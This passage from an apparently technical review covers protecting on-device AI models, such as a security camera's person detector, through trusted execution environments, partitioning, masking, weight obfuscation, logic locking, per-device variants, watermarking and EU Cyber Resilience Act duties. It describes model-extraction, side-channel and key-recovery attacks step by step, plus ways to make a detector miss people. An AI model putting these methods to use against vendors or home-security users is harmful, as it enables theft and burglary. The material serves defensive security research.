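Afterwards the system releases memory from the end of the region, so the region stays contiguous and the layers needed first for the next question are released last.

Wang and colleagues tested four eight-bit language models of 1.0 to 7.9 GB on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small computer with a Rockchip RK3588 chip and 16 GB of memory. Their main baseline was an unprotected system that also loaded weights from flash while computing. Compared with that baseline, the first word of an answer took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average, depending on the model and benchmark. With prompts of exactly 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it took up to 55.3% longer. The rest of the answer came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

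The wait for the first word was up to 8.5 times as long as with an unprotected model already in memory. Wang and colleagues call that baseline impractical because it occupies so much memory. Their objection is reasonable for a phone with an 8 GB model, but a security camera keeps a small detector loaded day and night, so the already-loaded model is the natural comparison there.

Memory is much tighter on a microcontroller. Kiri and colleagues used a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q development board with 64 KB of secure memory and 192 KB of ordinary memory. Their image classifier, a small ResNet, takes 76 KB, so it doesn't fit in the Secure World. VECODI runs it in ordinary memory and changes that memory's label as needed:

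1. The Secure World checks the hash of the inference code and the unencrypted weights, labels their memory secure, and decrypts the secret weights into memory that it also labels secure.
2. When a valid request arrives, it disables interrupts, labels the memory non-secure and runs the inference code. The chip has a single core, so with interrupts off no other software can run and look at the weights.
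3. When the code finishes, the Secure World wipes its working memory, labels the model secure again and turns interrupts back on.

An inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds, 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) more than an equivalent inference in the Normal World. The trusted code came to 1,523 lines, compared with 34,865 for a version that puts the whole inference program in the Secure World. Because the inference code runs with non-secure privileges, a bug in it may expose the model but not the device's keys.

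The 0.07% figure doesn't reflect that, with interrupts off, the device responds to nothing else for more than a second per image. That would be acceptable for a sensor that photographs a water meter every hour, but probably not for one that also controls a motor.

### Bringing the accelerator inside the boundary

An NPU reads and writes memory without going through the processor. If Linux controls the NPU, an intruder in Linux could use it to copy the model out of protected memory, unless the hardware blocks such access. If the Secure World has permanent control of the NPU, ordinary applications cannot use it. The manufacturer's driver is also written for Linux and will not run on a small secure operating system.

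The simplest option is to run the model without the accelerator. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* does this and focuses instead on getting existing model code to run in TrustZone. Developers usually have to rewrite their programs because OP-TEE has no standard C library and does not let an application start extra threads. The paper's solution is to compile the model to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that began in web browsers, and run it in a small WebAssembly runtime inside OP-TEE. The runtime confines the model's code, which helps to protect other trusted applications from it.

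The decryption key comes from a secret in the chip's fuses that only the Secure World can read. The device can therefore start its model without an internet connection, but the vendor loses control, as it does with any locally stored key.

On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin board, the image classifier MobileNetV2 ran 5.6% slower as a WebAssembly program in OP-TEE than as the same program on Linux. But it took about twice as long as ordinary compiled code on Linux, which is what most vendors would be switching from. A separate set of numerical benchmarks helps explain the difference. Moving compiled code from Linux into OP-TEE slowed it by only 2.6%, while switching from compiled code to WebAssembly inside OP-TEE slowed it by 22%. TrustZone itself therefore adds little overhead, and most of the slowdown comes from WebAssembly.

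MobileNetV2 was not tested as compiled code inside OP-TEE because the resulting 14.9 MiB application was too large to load. The tool that converts models to C code supports only about half of the operations in ONNX, a common model format. The design also uses a single thread and leaves the Jetson's graphics processor idle, a major drawback because people buy the board for that processor.

Larger models are too slow without an accelerator. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt on the ordinary processor, and the NPU processed the prompt 12.5 times faster. An earlier system, StrongBox, brought a phone's graphics processor into the protected area, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that it was flexible enough for secure computation beyond AI. But it required changes to the secure monitor. Moon and colleagues object that this adds code to the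 most privileged software on the chip and makes the system incompatible with the chip maker's firmware.

ASGARD avoids changing the monitor by lending the whole NPU to a protected virtual machine, which runs a cut-down Linux with the manufacturer's unmodified driver. Before the virtual machine uses the NPU, the hypervisor makes three changes:

- It gives this virtual machine, and no other software, access to the NPU's control registers.
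- It sets the IOMMU, the hardware that decides which memory each device may reach, so that the NPU can read the virtual machine's memory and no other device can.
- It resets the NPU, so that no data remain in it from the previous user.

This added about 2,000 lines of IOMMU driver to a hypervisor of 12,000 lines. Because the virtual machine runs the manufacturer's driver unchanged, it needs a much larger system than a typical secure operating system. That system takes up 17.4 MB even after Moon and colleagues removed everything the model did not need, and a flaw in it could expose the model.

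TZ-LLM keeps the model in TrustZone and splits the NPU driver instead. Two complete drivers would each have to set up the NPU from scratch, so every switch between them would take 32 milliseconds. In the split design, Linux still handles scheduling and power management, while a driver of about 1,000 lines in the Secure World launches the protected jobs. Linux's queue holds an empty placeholder for each protected job. When the placeholder's turn comes, the secure driver cuts off Linux's access to the NPU, waits for any ordinary job to finish, and only then lets the NPU reach protected memory. It also checks a sequence number, because an intruder in Linux might repeat jobs or run them out of order.

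TZ-LLM considers protecting memory with a hypervisor, as ASGARD does, but rejects the idea. In its tests, the second address translation that a hypervisor adds slowed ordinary applications by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst, and this slowdown would last as long as the protection stayed on. ASGARD measures the speed of the model but not of other software. TZ-LLM's own design also slows other applications, by up to 6.7%, but only while the model is processing a prompt. A phone owner who uses a language model a few times a day would probably prefer that. ASGARD's approach looks like the better fit for a camera whose main job is to run one detector continuously.

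### The cost of crossing the boundary

Even a protected model needs Linux for some tasks, and each switch to Linux and back takes time. When an NPU reaches an operation it does not support, it interrupts the processor, which runs the operation instead. Under ASGARD, the interrupt goes first to Linux and then to the virtual machine, and control passes back and forth between them before the model can continue. Delivering an interrupt took 3.7 times as long as it did without protection.

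Moon and colleagues reduced the number of crossings by changing the order of the calculations. Many models have parallel branches that do not depend on each other, so ASGARD collects the unsupported operations from several branches for the processor to handle together. The team tested six models on a Rockchip RK3588S, which is closely related to the chip in the TZ-LLM tests, and compared them with the same models running unprotected on the same NPU.

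| Model | Task | Exits to Linux: usual order / regrouped | Added time: usual order / regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | Image classification | 1 / 1 | 1.39% / unchanged |
| InceptionV3 | Image classification | 10 / 10 | 2.62% / unchanged |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | Object detection | 13 / 2 | 3.47% / −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | Object detection | 18 / 10 | 2.11% / 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | Text understanding | 26 / 16 | 15.16% / 6.07% |
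| Lite Transformer decoder | Text generation | 38 / 20 | 33.88% / 3.26% |

The object detectors are the closest to what a security camera runs, and the protection barely slows them. SSD-MobileNetV1 ran slightly faster with protection than without it, presumably because regrouping itself saves time and the unprotected version was not regrouped. The text models slowed down the most under the usual order because they finish within a few milliseconds and cross the boundary often.

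All this depends on the hypervisor being able to reset the NPU completely, and this was fairly easy on the Rockchip NPU. On Google's Pixel 6 phone, Moon and colleagues found that a reset request has to go through the Secure World, which would add code and delay. A camera maker that changes chip supplier would have to redo this part of the work.

### Placing only part of the model inside

Before designs like these, researchers mostly left the accelerator outside the TEE and protected only part of the model. They did so because running a whole model inside a TEE without an accelerator can make it up to 50 times slower, according to *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). If a few layers held everything worth stealing, the TEE could protect those layers while a fast, unprotected processor ran the rest.

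DarkneTZ (2020), the best-known early example, ran the last layers of a network in TrustZone because these reveal the most about whose data the vendor trained on. It left the first layers unprotected. Papers of this kind usually included a test in which an attacker used the exposed layers to copy the model. The copies performed about as badly as copies made only by querying the model, so the partitions seemed safe.

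Li and colleagues also let the attacker use models that anyone can download for free. This is realistic because few companies train a model from scratch. The camera's vendor would probably start with a public person detector and train it further on doorstep footage. A thief can take the exposed layers, fill in the missing ones with the corresponding layers of the public model, and then train the combined model a little on the real camera's outputs.

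The team sorted partitioning methods published between 2018 and 2023 into five groups and attacked one from each. Attacks on the partitioned models were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as attacks on a fully shielded model, compared with 4.57 times for a model with no protection. At least one of the five methods therefore gave almost no protection against this attacker, and even the best made little difference. Changing how much of the model each method protected was not a practical fix, because the right amount differed for every combination of model and data.

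Li and colleagues blame the practice of training the whole model before dividing it, which may leave traces of the private data in every layer. Their method, TEESlice, divides the model before training. The public model stays frozen outside the TEE, where it reveals only what an attacker could already download. The vendor trains only small additional pieces, called slices, on its own data, and these run inside the TEE. A pruning step then shrinks the slices as far as possible without losing much accuracy. Attacks on the result did no better than attacks on a fully shielded model, and the method needed a tenth of the computation of other partitioning methods. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), the first version of this work, reported the same result even against an attacker with a large amount of data.

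This approach requires the vendor to redesign and retrain its model. Kiri and colleagues note that spreading slices over many layers means crossing the boundary many times. Wang and colleagues object that the protection is not end to end, because part of the model still runs outside the isolated part of the chip. An intruder in Linux who cannot steal the slices might still interfere with the public part.

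In language models, the private pieces are usually adapters, small matrices that adjust the frozen public weights. For a 4,096 × 4,096 public matrix, an adapter can be the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix. Together these two contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the public matrix. Adapters are small enough to protect in the TEE, but data have to enter and leave it at each one.

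*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this delay by protecting fewer adapters. It adds random noise to the adapters during training to identify those most useful to a thief, then compresses these and runs them in the TEE, while the rest run on the graphics processor. In experiments, a thief's copy reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the whole model was shielded. Answers came two to three times faster than with earlier partitioning methods, and the TEE needed a quarter of the memory.

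AegisGuard again leaves privately trained weights unprotected, which TEESlice was designed to avoid. AegisGuard's safety depends on how well the experiments anticipate future attacks, and the partitions that Li and colleagues broke had also passed their designers' tests. The speed gain may justify the risk for a model of modest value. For an expensive model, TEESlice's separation is easier to justify because it does not depend on ranking the weights correctly.

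Another approach, with a discouraging record so far, is to disguise the weights before sending them to the accelerator and undo the disguise inside the TEE. *Game of Arrows* (2025) reports a weakness common to the existing lightweight schemes for language models. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) attacks designs that save time by preparing a fixed set of secret values in advance and reusing it. *LoRO*, a more recent scheme, reports that answers take 1.49 times as long as without protection, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE, and that a thief gains no more than from a fully shielded model. But LoRO also reuses a few secret factors across all layers, so some caution seems wise.

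Much of this dispute disappears when the protected area can include the accelerator. Moon and colleagues compared ASGARD with a simulation of ShadowNet, a system that disguises weights and leaves the NPU outside the protected area. ASGARD protected all of MobileNetV1 and was 4.3 times faster. With a suitable chip, the camera's vendor has little reason to split a small detector. Partitioning still makes sense for devices whose protected area cannot include the accelerator, and for microcontrollers with very little memory.

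VECODI's test is an example of the latter. It kept only the last three layers of the ResNet (about half of the model by size) secret and left the others readable in flash storage. Li and colleagues found this kind of division, made after training, inadequate. VECODI can also keep the entire model secret, and a vendor that started from a public model would be better off using that option or TEESlice's method.

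### Secret weights and correct answers

A TEE can keep a model's weights secret without guaranteeing that anyone receives its true answer. The reverse is also possible, as Slalom demonstrated in 2018. In Slalom, the TEE sends the heavy calculations to an untrusted accelerator and then checks the results. This saves time because a matrix product is much cheaper to check than to compute. Suppose a layer multiplies a weight matrix W by an input matrix X, and the accelerator returns Y. The TEE picks a random vector r and tests whether

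Y r = W (X r)

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, computing W X in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while the test takes three million. A wrong Y almost always fails the test if the numbers in r come from a large enough range. Slalom can also hide the inputs from the accelerator. But as Oesch and colleagues point out, the weights are still exposed to the accelerator, so a vendor who wants to keep them secret needs some other protection.

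ASGARD and TZ-LLM instead aim to keep the weights secret, and in both, Linux still passes inputs in and answers out. If the camera used ASGARD, an intruder in Linux could feed the protected detector an old picture of an empty porch, or replace the answer "person" with "nobody". The intruder could also send false interrupts, so that the model continued before the NPU had finished and computed with incomplete results. Moon and colleagues think it would be hard to extract weights this way, but a wrong answer could still let a burglar go undetected.

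VECODI is the only one of the four new designs that lets an outsider check the model's result. The protected code reads the sensor itself and then runs the model. The Secure World signs a statement that covers the code, the model's identity, a counter and the result. A server can then verify that this model produced this result on this device, without seeing the picture. The signature adds 230 milliseconds, about a fifth of the inference time and far more than the 0.07% overhead. An intruder could still block the message, though a server that expects regular signed reports would detect that one was missing.

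VECODI also limits how often anyone may query the model, to stop thieves from copying it through its answers. The vendor sets the limit, and each request carries a signed counter. This would suit a medical device that runs a few tests a day, but it would do little for a camera. A camera that checks one frame per second produces 86,400 answers a day in normal use, and Huckelberry and colleagues needed 50,000 to train their substitute models.

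| Design | What it keeps secret | What it protects from alteration | Attacks its designers exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASGARD | The whole model | The virtual machine's software, but not the camera image or the reported answer | Physical attacks, side channels |
| TZ-LLM | The whole model and its intermediate results | The weights and the NPU jobs, but not the prompt or the delivered answer | Physical attacks on memory, side channels, code-breaking, denial of service |
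| VECODI | Whichever part the vendor encrypts | Code, weights, sensor reading and result, with signed proof | Side channels, fault injection, invasive hardware changes, denial of service |
| WebAssembly runtime | The whole model | The model file and the runtime, but not the input or the delivered answer | Side channels, fault injection, invasive physical attacks, hardware supply-chain attacks, quantum code-breaking |
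| TEESlice | The private slices | No general guarantee for the part outside the TEE | Side channels, physical attacks |

Even with these exclusions, the designs offer some protection if someone opens the camera. A thief who reads the flash chip, as Folkesson did, would find only encrypted weights, apart from any the vendor chose to leave public. The designers make no claim about a thief who then measures the chip's power use or disturbs its voltage.

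Software can also exploit some side channels. Under ASGARD, Linux can measure the time between NPU interrupts, which may reveal which operations the model is performing. TZ-LLM exposes the sizes of the blocks of weights and the duration of each NPU job. Both leaks concern the model's structure, not the weights themselves. Wang and colleagues knew of no public report of anyone stealing an on-device language model's weights through a side channel.

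## Planning for a device that has been captured

An attacker can buy the camera and work on it for months without the vendor knowing. Oesch and colleagues argue that an attacker with enough resources will probably extract an encrypted file, the usable weights, or a substitute model that imitates the original. The vendor has to protect every unit it sells, because the attacker needs to succeed only once and can buy more cameras to practise on. The isolation designs offer little reassurance because their designers left most physical attacks out of scope.

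In one respect a model is an easier target than an encryption key. A chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it processes, so an attacker can work out secret numbers by comparing many measurements. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, note that encryption systems usually replace their keys, which limits how many measurements an attacker can collect of each one, whereas a model's weights stay the same. They estimate that copying a small network takes around a million queries if the attacker uses queries alone, but only a few thousand with power measurements.

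Even if extraction is likely, the vendor can make it less valuable by limiting how many devices it unlocks. Suppose that opening a camera takes €5,000 of skilled work. The attacker pays five cents per camera if the result unlocks 100,000 cameras, but €5,000 if it unlocks only one, and few home cameras are worth that much to an attacker.

Oesch and colleagues propose judging a design by what an attacker can obtain from one device, what that lets the attacker do to other devices, and how the defenders can detect unauthorised changes and recover from them.

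### Keys that work on one camera only

The cheapest measure is to give every camera its own credentials and keys. The Tapo C200 instead used one private key for every unit. The factory has to create and register a secret for each chip, which is a modest cost for a product that already has a serial number. Even with unique keys, if all the cameras run the same detector, someone who decrypts it on one camera has the detector used on all of them.

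A key in permanent storage remains readable even when the power is off. A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids this by deriving the key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. When the camera powers on, each cell of its working memory settles at 0 or 1, and many cells favour the same value every time, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip.

Li and Merchant (2026), in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, review 37 designs that obtain such patterns from existing hardware through software alone. In the designs based on start-up memory, two chips differed in about 43% to 51% of bits, where 50% is ideal, while repeated readings of one chip differed in at most 10%. A vendor could in principle add such a PUF to cameras it has already sold. But most of the designs need an enrolment step to find settings or stable bits, which is awkward for a camera that is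 already installed.

A decryption key works only if every bit is correct. *PDF* (2026), a paper on tracing copied models, gives a typical error rate of 1% to 5% for physical unclonable functions (PUFs), so a 256-bit key read from a PUF would have about 3 to 13 wrong bits each time. The camera therefore needs error-correcting data that do not reveal the key. The corrected key is also present in the chip while the camera uses it, and an attacker may be able to measure it then.

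### Making measurements less useful

Masking protects a value by splitting it into random shares. For a secret bit s, the chip draws a random bit r and works with r and s XOR r (which is 1 when s and r differ). Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever s is, so measuring one share alone reveals nothing about s. The chip has to carry both shares through every step, including activation functions and memory transfers.

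Dubey and colleagues masked a small network for recognising handwritten digits on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. Masking raised the product of chip area and running time to between 4.7 and 5.4 times that of the unprotected design. Nearly all of the increase came from area, since each inference took only 3% longer. *MaskedNet* (2019), an earlier design from the same group, took 7,248 clock cycles per inference, compared with 3,192 without masking.

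The newer design withstood tests with up to two million power measurements, which took a week to record. Dubey and colleagues suggest this is enough, because an attacker with a few million queries could copy such a network without measuring its power use. An attacker who combines measurements of both shares can still get further. Processing the neurons in random order makes that harder and needs hardly any extra circuitry, although Oesch and colleagues cite attacks that recover the random order from measurements.

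Hiding is meant to make an operation's power use or timing less informative. MaskedNet used it for one part of the circuit, and a statistical test could tell the secret values apart after 40,000 measurements in a low-noise laboratory setup.

The camera's vendor cannot add masking to an NPU that it buys ready-made. On microcontrollers, masking is computationally infeasible, according to a 2024 survey described by Tsiatsikas and colleagues.

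### Rearranging the weights without changing the answers

A potentially cheaper idea is to change the stored numbers regularly while the network goes on computing the same function, so that measurements from different runs no longer line up. Oesch and colleagues consider a hidden layer followed by another layer:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), z = Vh + c

Here x is the input, W and V are weights, and b and c are constants. ReLU is an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons and D a diagonal matrix of positive scale factors. The device then stores

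W' = DPW, b' = DPb, V' = VP^T D^-1

Scaling a number by a positive factor before ReLU gives the same result as scaling it afterwards, so the new hidden values are h' = DPh. The next layer cancels the scaling and the reordering, because V'h' = VP^T D^-1 DPh = Vh.

In an example with two neurons and the input x1 = 2, x2 = 1, the transformation swaps the neurons, then multiplies the new first one by 2 and the new second one by 4.

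| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | ReLU(x1 + 2·x2) = 4 | ReLU(6·x1 − 2·x2 + 2) = 12 |
| Second neuron | ReLU(3·x1 − x2 + 1) = 6 | ReLU(4·x1 + 8·x2) = 16 |
| Output | 1·4 + 2·6 + 1 = 17 | 1·12 + 0.25·16 + 1 = 17 |

The transformation has changed every weight in the hidden layer without changing the output. ReLU6, a variant common in small image models, also caps values at 6. With ReLU6, the original network still gives 17, but the transformed one caps both neurons and gives 1·6 + 0.25·6 + 1 = 8.5. Scaling also fails for curved activation functions such as GELU and sigmoid, though reordering alone still works.

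Quantization also introduces errors. If the device could store only whole numbers, the weight 0.25 would become 0 and the output would fall to 13. Real eight-bit formats have finer steps, so the errors are smaller, but a large scale factor can also push a weight beyond the format's range.

The security gain is uncertain even where the arithmetic works. The transformed weights are a complete working model, so a thief can copy and use them without reversing the transformation. Scaling by positive factors leaves every weight's sign unchanged. If the camera rearranges its weights only at start-up, an attacker can take many measurements before the next restart, but rearranging them for every image adds computation. Each transformation also changes the weights' hash, so the camera can no longer check them directly against the signed manifest. The manifest would have to cover the original model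 and the code that transforms it.

Reordering and scaling are also weak disguises for weights that an attacker can see. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examine schemes that disguise a language model's weights before sending them to an untrusted accelerator. A list of weights can be pictured as an arrow, and neither reordering nor scaling changes the direction of any arrow, so an attacker can match the arrows to those of the public model the vendor started from. Their attack extracted accurate copies of models protected by several published schemes, including LoRO. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack on ArrowCloak, another of these schemes, that needs no queries to the victim's model.

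### Models that need a key in the chip

A vendor can also train a model to work properly only with a secret that the chip holds. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, call their version a Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN). Each protected neuron has a key bit K, and the chip computes

z = (−1)^K (Ax + b)

before applying ReLU, where A and b are the neuron's weights and constant. A key bit of 1 flips the sign. The vendor trains the model with the key in place, so the weights suit that key and no other. In the original tests, unauthorised use lowered accuracy by 73% to 80%.

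In 2024, Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, recovered HPNN keys without reading them from the chip. Their attacker has the locked weights and a working device that returns output scores. For each protected neuron, the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker uses the weights to find an input for which the neuron's value before ReLU is exactly zero.
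2. They change the input slightly, so that this neuron's value moves and no other value in its layer does.
3. They check whether the device's output changes. If it does, the value has become positive and ReLU lets it through. If it does not, ReLU is blocking a negative value.

The attacker knows which way the value would have moved without a flip, so the result reveals K. When no suitable input exists, the attack estimates the missing bits by training and checks them against the next layer. It recovered every bit in all 12 tests, taking between 0.18 seconds and just under two hours. The most demanding test took 122,744 queries, which would take about a day and a half on a camera that checks one frame per second. A camera that reveals only alerts would resist the attack better than one that reveals scores, but someone who controls its operating system can often read the scores too.

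The same tests show that a lock may do very little to stop someone without the key. With random wrong keys, a ResNet image classifier still scored 94.9% to 95.2%, compared with 95.2% with the right one. Flipping 64 to 196 neurons was presumably too small a change to disturb a network of that size. Attackers can also get around a lock by retraining the model. *Deep-Lock* (2020), which proposes a rival scheme, cites HPNN-locked models that attackers could retrain without the key to 82.43% and 78.53% accuracy on two sets of images.

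Taking the key from a PUF does not make up for a weak locking scheme. In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025) studied a scheme in which a 256-bit PUF key determines which neighbouring columns of a weight matrix to swap. Each correct swap tends to improve accuracy a little, so an attacker can test the bits one at a time instead of trying every possible key, which would be infeasible. With 5,000 labelled images, the attack recovered about 85% of the bits in seven minutes and raised accuracy from 58% to 93%, close to the original 96%. A network trained from scratch on the same images reached 59%. Basak and colleagues used the same key for all three layers, which probably made the attack easier.

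Ordinary encryption gives an attacker no such feedback, because a key with one wrong bit produces only noise. For the camera, encrypting the model with a device-unique key looks like a better use of a PUF than scrambling the weights.

### A different model on every camera

A shirt designed to deceive one camera might not deceive the others if each camera runs a different model. Retraining the model for every camera is too expensive, so two methods from October 2026 produce variants of a model that has already been trained.

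VeilNN, by Zhang and colleagues, changes both the model's structure and its weights. It inserts groups of neurons whose contributions cancel out, splits and merges layers, and then slightly alters the weights. In *Mind Your Boundaries*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) present BMO, which keeps the structure and adds random noise to the direction of each row of weights without changing the row's length. They found that changing the directions disrupted attacks far more than changing the lengths did.

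| | VeilNN | BMO |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that failed on other devices, on average | 49.19% | 68.68% |
| Accuracy lost on ordinary images | 3.29% on average | 1.08 percentage points |
| Attack success with one device's model | 45.51% | 24.04% |
| Attack success with the vendor's original model | 80.03% | At least 54.01% |

The last two rows use a moderate noise setting, except BMO's final figure, which uses the strongest. BMO's lead is partly due to scoring. Its tests count an attack as successful only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose, while VeilNN's count any wrong answer. For a burglar, any answer except "person" would be enough. Both teams tested image classifiers, not detectors. BMO lost 3 to 6 percentage points of protection with 16-bit numbers at moderate noise, so the eight-bit weights common on cheap cameras would need their own test.

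Under either method, the vendor's original model becomes a valuable secret, and an attacker may be able to approximate it by combining copies from several cameras. Independent random noise tends to average out, so combining 25 BMO copies should reduce it to about a fifth. VeilNN's structural changes are meant to make such comparisons harder. Oesch and colleagues want researchers to report how protection changes with the number of captured devices, and they regard the fleet-wide benefit as unproven. Models with different weights may still share weaknesses, and shared passwords or firmware bugs would let an attacker bypass the model.

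Diversity also multiplies the vendor's work. Testing one variant on 10,000 images at 20 milliseconds each takes 200 seconds. Testing 100,000 variants would take one machine 231 days, and the vendor would have to repeat the tests for every update. Each variant needs its own signed manifest, and a customer's complaint about missed detections might apply to only one camera.

A vendor could settle for 20 model variants, distributed evenly at random across its cameras. An attacker who opened 14 cameras would then, on average, have the exact model used by about half the fleet. This would usefully hinder a casual attacker, but only slightly hinder a well-funded group. It would not prevent theft for resale, since any of the 20 variants detects people well enough.

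### Tracing a stolen copy

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets the vendor prove ownership of a stolen model. Oesch and colleagues describe two kinds, one embedded in the weights and one that makes the model respond distinctively to secret inputs. The second kind can help when the vendor can query a suspect product but not open it.

A watermark shared by the whole fleet identifies the vendor, but finding out which camera leaked requires a different mark, or fingerprint, in each copy. Some cameras may still end up sharing a mark. *PDF* warns that a ten-bit PUF may distinguish only about 256 devices instead of 1,024, because some bits are biased or unstable. In a fleet of 100,000, roughly 390 cameras would then share each mark. Even a unique mark identifies only the camera, which the culprit may have bought second-hand.

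Thieves can try to remove marks by retraining the model, deleting some of its connections, or training a new model on its answers. Thieves with several copies can also look for differences between them. The vendor has nothing to inspect if a thief uses the model privately.

Chen, Fu and colleagues instead use fingerprints for prevention. In their system, DeepAttest, a trusted execution environment checks each model for the device's own fingerprint and lets only models that carry it run. This stops people from running unapproved models on protected hardware, but a thief can still run the vendor's model on hardware without the check.

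### Detecting a compromise and recovering from it

To supplement attestation, the vendor can occasionally send each camera canaries, which are test images with known answers. A wrong answer suggests someone has altered the model. Canaries are most useful against a hidden trigger in an officially signed release, which every signature check would accept. They can easily miss the trigger, though, because no finite set of images covers every possible one. A compromised camera may also recognise the test images and answer them correctly.

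False alarms are a serious problem in a large fleet. If a daily check wrongly flags one healthy camera in a thousand, a fleet of 100,000 produces 100 false alarms a day. Cutting off each flagged camera would leave more homes unprotected than most attackers could. A second test and a message to the owner would be a more sensible first step.

Once the vendor is confident that a camera is compromised, it can revoke that camera's credentials, provided each camera has its own and none holds a key that can sign software for the others. The vendor also needs a way to readmit a repaired camera, and a rule for cameras that are offline when the revocation goes out. Oesch and colleagues present these measures as proposals and research questions, and did not test them on a fleet.

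Some chips can respond to tampering without waiting for the vendor. They monitor voltage and temperature and erase their keys when a reading looks like an attack. An attacker who cannot steal the model may trigger the erasure on purpose to disable the device. Oesch and colleagues give the examples of shutting down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment. A burglar might do the same to an outdoor camera by disturbing its power supply. The camera's designer could limit the damage by having the chip erase only the model's key, so that the camera keeps recording and tells its owner that person detection has stopped.

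## What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of the device

The CRA, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires a product to have "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". Annex I also lists thirteen specific properties, such as protecting the integrity of data, and each applies where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that it is relevant. The manufacturer chooses how to meet these requirements, none of which names verified boot, a trusted execution environment or device-unique keys.

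The Act covers hardware and software that a business supplies in the EU and that can connect, even indirectly, to another device or a network. This includes the camera. The Act excludes cars and medical devices because other EU laws set cybersecurity rules for them. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning the company that sells the product under its own name. A retailer that puts its brand on an imported camera takes on the manufacturer's duties.

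### The risk assessment

Article 13 requires the manufacturer to assess the camera's cybersecurity risks, based on its intended purpose, foreseeable use and operating conditions, what needs protecting, and how long people are expected to use it. In the assessment, the manufacturer must state whether each of the thirteen properties applies and how the camera provides those that do. If a property does not apply, the manufacturer must clearly justify this in the technical documentation. The manufacturer must keep the assessment up to date throughout the camera's support period.

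The Act defines a cybersecurity risk as a combination of how much loss an incident would cause and how likely the incident is. Two products with the same chip can therefore need different protection. A burglar can unscrew an outdoor camera and rewrite its flash chip, but a vibration sensor in a locked factory cabinet is much harder to reach. The camera's vendor would probably struggle to justify leaving out a check at every boot, because the check costs so little. Still, the vendor could comply with another measure that dealt with the risk equally well.

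On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on how it interprets the Act. The guidance has 84 pages and 67 examples, according to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a summary by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK. It is not binding, but in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) the law firm Jones Day expects two groups to consult it: market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, and notified bodies, which are independent assessors that governments approve.

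Under the guidance, a manufacturer cannot accept a remaining risk merely because it suits the company's risk tolerance, strategy or budget, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). If the available measures do not reduce the risk enough, the manufacturer may have to change the design or the product's purpose. SCHUTZWERK gives the example of a manual that tells customers to use a product only on trusted networks, which does not replace authentication on the control interface. By the same reasoning, advising owners to mount the camera out of reach would not replace protecting its storage.

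SCHUTZWERK recommends keeping a register that links each risk to a measure. An entry for the camera might look like this:

- Threat: an intruder on the home network raises the alert threshold so high that the camera never reports a person.
- Function affected: person alerts.
- Assumption: other devices on the network may already be compromised.
- Measure: the signed manifest covers the settings file, and the runtime checks the file before loading it.
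- Evidence: in a test, the camera rejects edited settings and warns the owner.
- Remaining risk: an intruder who controls the operating system changes the threshold in memory.
- User information: what the warning means and how to restore the camera.

The vendor would then have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable or calls for isolating the model as well.

### Applying Annex I to the camera and its model

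The Act's integrity requirement is the one closest to verified boot. The camera must protect data, commands, programs and configuration from changes that the user has not authorised, and it must report corruption. This covers the weights, the alert threshold, the camera image and the alert itself. The requirement applies during processing as well as in storage and transmission, so checking a signature when the model loads may only partly meet it. A camera that rejects an altered model and then stops detecting people without reporting the problem would also fall short.

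The Act requires protection against changes the user hasn't authorised, which is a slightly awkward fit for signature checks because they enforce the vendor's approval. Users usually accept the vendor's updates, so the two requirements conflict only when a user wants to install a model the vendor hasn't approved.

The confidentiality requirement applies to data "personal or other" and gives state-of-the-art encryption as an example of how to meet it. Video of someone's home is the most obvious data to protect. A private key shared by every unit, like the one in the Tapo C200, would be hard to defend. The wording is broad enough to include model weights, but the case for encrypting them depends on the risk assessment. The case is fairly strong if a stolen model would help burglars fool other cameras, but weaker if the only danger is that a competitor copies the detector, since the Act is mainly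 meant to protect the people and organisations that use products. A vendor has little reason to encrypt a detector that anyone can download.

Products must also come with secure default settings and a way to return to their original state. For the camera, secure defaults mean no shared password, no open debugging port and signature checks switched on. The Act does not define "original state", but the sensible reading is that a reset erases the owner's data and restores the default settings while keeping the newest approved firmware and model. Restoring the factory software could bring back an old model with a known weakness, which rollback protection would then block from starting.

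The device must support security updates and, where appropriate, install them automatically by default. The owner must be able to postpone an update or turn automatic updates off. Where technically feasible, the vendor must also supply security updates separately from new features. This is difficult with a neural network because retraining can change every weight, and the same new file may both stop a deceptive shirt from fooling the model and add parcel recognition. The vendor could train two versions, but it would have to test and maintain both.

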